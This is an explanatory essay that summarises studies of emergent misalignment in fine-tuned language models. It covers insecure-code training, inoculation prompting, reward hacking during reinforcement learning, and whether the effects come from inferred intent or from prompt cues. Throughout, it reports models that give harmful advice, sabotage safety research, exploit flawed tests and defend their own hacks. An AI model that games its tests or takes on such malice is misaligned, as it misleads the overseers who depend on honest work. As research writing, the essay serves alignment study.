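Developers of large language models train them on far more examples than they could ever ask an expert about, and some of those examples break rules. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with example responses and adjust the model so that it gives those responses a higher probability. This is behavioural cloning. The state is the prompt plus the response so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. For a prompt x and a response made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training reduces

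−Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where π is the probability that the model gives to each token.

Unlike IRL, fine-tuning does not compute a reward function, so there is no inferred objective to inspect. Researchers have to work out what a model has learned by testing it on prompts unlike those in training. As with reward ambiguity, very different models can fit the same examples. One might write bad code only when asked to program, while another might try to harm users in any conversation.

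### Insecure code with and without an excuse

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that 20% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, or 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

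Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had users ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset made the models broadly misaligned.

The educational dataset is the main evidence that the apparent reason for a violation affects what a model learns, because it differed from the insecure-code dataset only in the requests. Betley and colleagues suggested that an educational request gives a non-malicious reason for the insecure code, much as a broken-down lorry explains why a driver crosses the line. A helpful programmer would supply flaws on request, so requested flaws are hardly evidence of malice. Fine-tuning could have a similar effect without weighing evidence, because making a model more malicious in general raises the probability of unrequested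 flaws much more than that of requested ones.

Later tests weakened this result for one model. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the educational dataset and found almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When they added wording about preparing materials for a class, the rate rose to 7.1%. GPT-4.1 trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wording, so the wording alone did not cause the increase.

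GPT-4o trained on the educational dataset gave misaligned answers 0.3% of the time with the educational wording and 0.4% with a coding template, far below the 65% that coding cues produced after training on unexplained insecure code. The 65% figure comes from a different study, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that misalignment rates can shift substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold. Scoring differences are unlikely to explain so large a gap. The educational requests seem to have prevented most of the misalignment in GPT-4o, but in GPT-4.1 they partly hid it.

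### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Two papers from October 2025 describe a related method, inoculation prompting. Developers add a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, leave the responses unchanged, and omit the request when they use the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts told the model that it always speaks Spanish, the fine-tuned model answered new questions in English, often in capitals. They then trained on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), and unpopular but harmless tastes in art, music and literature. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced misaligned answers for all three datasets.

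The instruction had to describe the behaviour. For insecure code, a prompt that mentioned subtle errors worked, but a similar prompt without that mention and a meaningless string did not. After training, the inoculated models still wrote insecure code when the instruction was removed. Tan and colleagues suggest this is because the instruction targeted the broad misalignment rather than the narrow habit.

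They propose that the instruction makes the responses less surprising to the model, which leaves less for training to change. If a model gives a token probability p, training pushes up that token's score with strength 1 − p. Suppose a model would write a flawed line 1% of the time when asked for ordinary code and 60% of the time when asked for flawed code. The push towards the flaw is then 0.99 in the first case and 0.40 in the second.

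Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that prompts that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training generally suppressed it better afterwards. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases they tested. In the fifth, the model had not yet learned to follow instructions, so none of the prompts produced the behaviour.

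The experiments covered code that passes only the visible test, restaurant ratings that depend on an irrelevant detail, agreement with users about maths, and rude replies on Reddit. Inoculation reduced the unwanted behaviour in all four settings without much loss of ability. With two of the four instructions tested, a model trained only on cheating code wrote more correct solutions than it had before training.

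The method is sensitive to wording. In the maths experiment, one instruction told the model to behave as if the user's solution was correct, and replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. Developers also have to know in advance what they want to prevent. Inoculation made two of the six models more likely to misbehave when asked to. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that, on a version of the maths test rebuilt to exclude shortcuts, inoculated models rarely both rejected the user's false claim and gave the right answer.

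### Permission to cheat on tests

In these experiments, researchers supplied the responses. In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own attempts at a task, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If a coding test passes any program that exits early, the model may learn to write programs that exit early instead of solving the problem.

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to reward hack on the company's own coding tasks also became misaligned elsewhere, for example by sabotaging safety research. Dubiński and colleagues report that presenting the hacks as acceptable in the training prompts reduced this broader misalignment by 75% to 90%, and that Anthropic has started using the technique to train Claude. When the researchers instead added the permission to finished attempts and fine-tuned a model on those, the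 model was still misaligned, especially on tasks where it had to take actions.

Attempts to reproduce the study with open models have had mixed results. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute trained models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families for *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The models usually learned to hack, but only some became noticeably misaligned. The researchers also trained a small Olmo model six times, each with a different instruction about hacking, and giving it permission to hack had no clear benefit. This is weak evidence against inoculation, because they tested each instruction in only one run and there was little misalignment to prevent.

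Jose and Stastny (2026) got clearer results with Llama 3.3 70B in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained it on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, repeating each version of the experiment five times. Models that learned to hack without permission became more misaligned. Models trained with permission in the prompt also hacked, but in other situations they behaved about as well as models that had never learned to hack.

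### An inferred intention or a cue

These results have two main explanations. Training may shift a model towards whatever intentions would best account for the examples, so explaining the examples in the prompt prevents a general shift towards malice. Or the model may learn to misbehave only when a prompt resembles the training prompts, and appear harmless because developers have removed that cue.

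Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, make the main case for the cue explanation. In models trained on insecure code, one irrelevant prompt significantly reduced emergent misalignment, as did training with one standard system prompt and testing with another. Inoculation stopped working on this dataset when they used many rewordings of the same request. They conclude that a cue explains part of the effect in at least some cases, but can't say how much. They used weaker models than Tan and colleagues, and each data point came from a single training run.

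Restoring the training prompt often brings the misalignment back. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) inoculated a small Qwen model with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. The model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt. The 48.1% figure is hard to interpret because the prompt is an explicit instruction to be malicious.

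Testing a model with an instruction that means the opposite of the training instruction gives better evidence that the training instruction acts as a cue. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Most of the resulting models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler without the instruction, but did so at substantial rates when told never to adopt unexpected characters. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) similarly reports that negating the training instruction often still produced misaligned behaviour, although the strength of the effect varied widely between runs.

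The cue may be something other than wording. Kwon and colleagues compared the model's internal activity under each test prompt with its average activity on the training prompts. Similarity in activity predicted how much misalignment a prompt would bring back (rank correlation 0.89) better than similarity in text did (0.67). This makes the two explanations less distinct, since the internal activity may represent something like malicious intent, though the result is only a correlation.

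Other findings are hard to explain with a cue alone. Tan and colleagues' models kept writing insecure code after the instruction was dropped, but if the instruction had worked only as a cue, dropping it should have hidden the insecure code along with the broader misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that a strong inoculation prompt cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%. Prompts that asked for the unwanted trait worked better than placebo prompts. Some of the protection remained even when the researchers restored the inoculation prompt, which would have removed that protection if it were only a cue.

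In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on false but harmless answers about maths, trivia, cooking and sports. In maths, the misalignment rate rose from 4% when the training answers were slightly wrong to over 60% when they were most wrong. This difference does not depend on removing a prompt.

They then made two training sets for each of 12 false claims about recent events. For one set, they instructed a model to assert the claim and never admit that it was false. For the other, they described a world in which the claim was true. They removed these instructions before fine-tuning. The models trained on the second set were less misaligned for 11 of the 12 claims.

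The researchers also estimated from each model's internal activity how strongly it still represented the true fact. Among models trained on the first set, those that represented the fact more strongly were more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.96. This resembles the difference between an expert who knowingly breaks a rule and one who has misunderstood it. But the two training sets also differed in wording, so the experiment doesn't prove that representing the fact caused the misalignment.

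Even if models do pick up on intentions, the prompt may not need to justify the bad behaviour. The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" explains why a response is harmful without justifying it, and it still works as an inoculation. In a comment on *Inoculation prompting*, a forum post about the method, a project member suggests that the prompt works by making the model behave worse than the training examples, so that training creates no pressure to strengthen the bad behaviour.

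The dataset of unpopular tastes is hard to reconcile with any explanation based on malice, because liking out-of-tune recorder solos harms nobody. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model still detects malign intent in the examples. That would explain why the malicious-assistant prompt helped, but they offer no separate evidence for it.

### Training on reasons

Developers could also include reasons in the training data. In October 2026, OpenAI wrote in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it was exploring training methods meant to teach models why its principles matter. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) describes a way to train models to reason about whatever principles they are given during use. On principles held back from training, judges preferred the trained models' responses in 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons with models that only had the principles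 in their system prompt, and in 66.8% to 86.9% of comparisons with models prompted to reflect on the principles.

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether including reasons in the training data reduces the misalignment that returns when an inoculation prompt is restored. They trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers, with an inoculation prompt that presented the task as a game. When they restored the prompt after training, 18.4% of the model's answers to other questions were misaligned. They then trained on answers from a model that had reasoned before responding, for example by noting that the user wanted a wrong answer. The rate fell to 3.1% when the training data included this reasoning and to 6.3% when they removed it, so most of the improvement occurred even without written reasons in the data.

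Before reinforcement learning, Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents presenting reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. After learning to hack, these models scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a misalignment scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for hacking models that had not seen the documents. This suggests that believing hacking is acceptable is not enough to prevent misalignment. Giving permission to hack in the prompt during reinforcement learning still generally helped, although one version of the prompt worked unreliably.

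Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 19,000 documents that described reward hackers as consequentialists, who judge actions by their results. When the model learned to hack, it also gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. They conclude that training on documents can add a link between two traits more easily than it can break an existing one, such as the link between cheating and malice. They tested only one model, and their documents contained only a tiny amount of text compared with its original training data.

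Interviewing the models would not have revealed the problem, because those trained on the documents described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, stuck to this view in debates, and rated their own hacks more favourably than the original model did.
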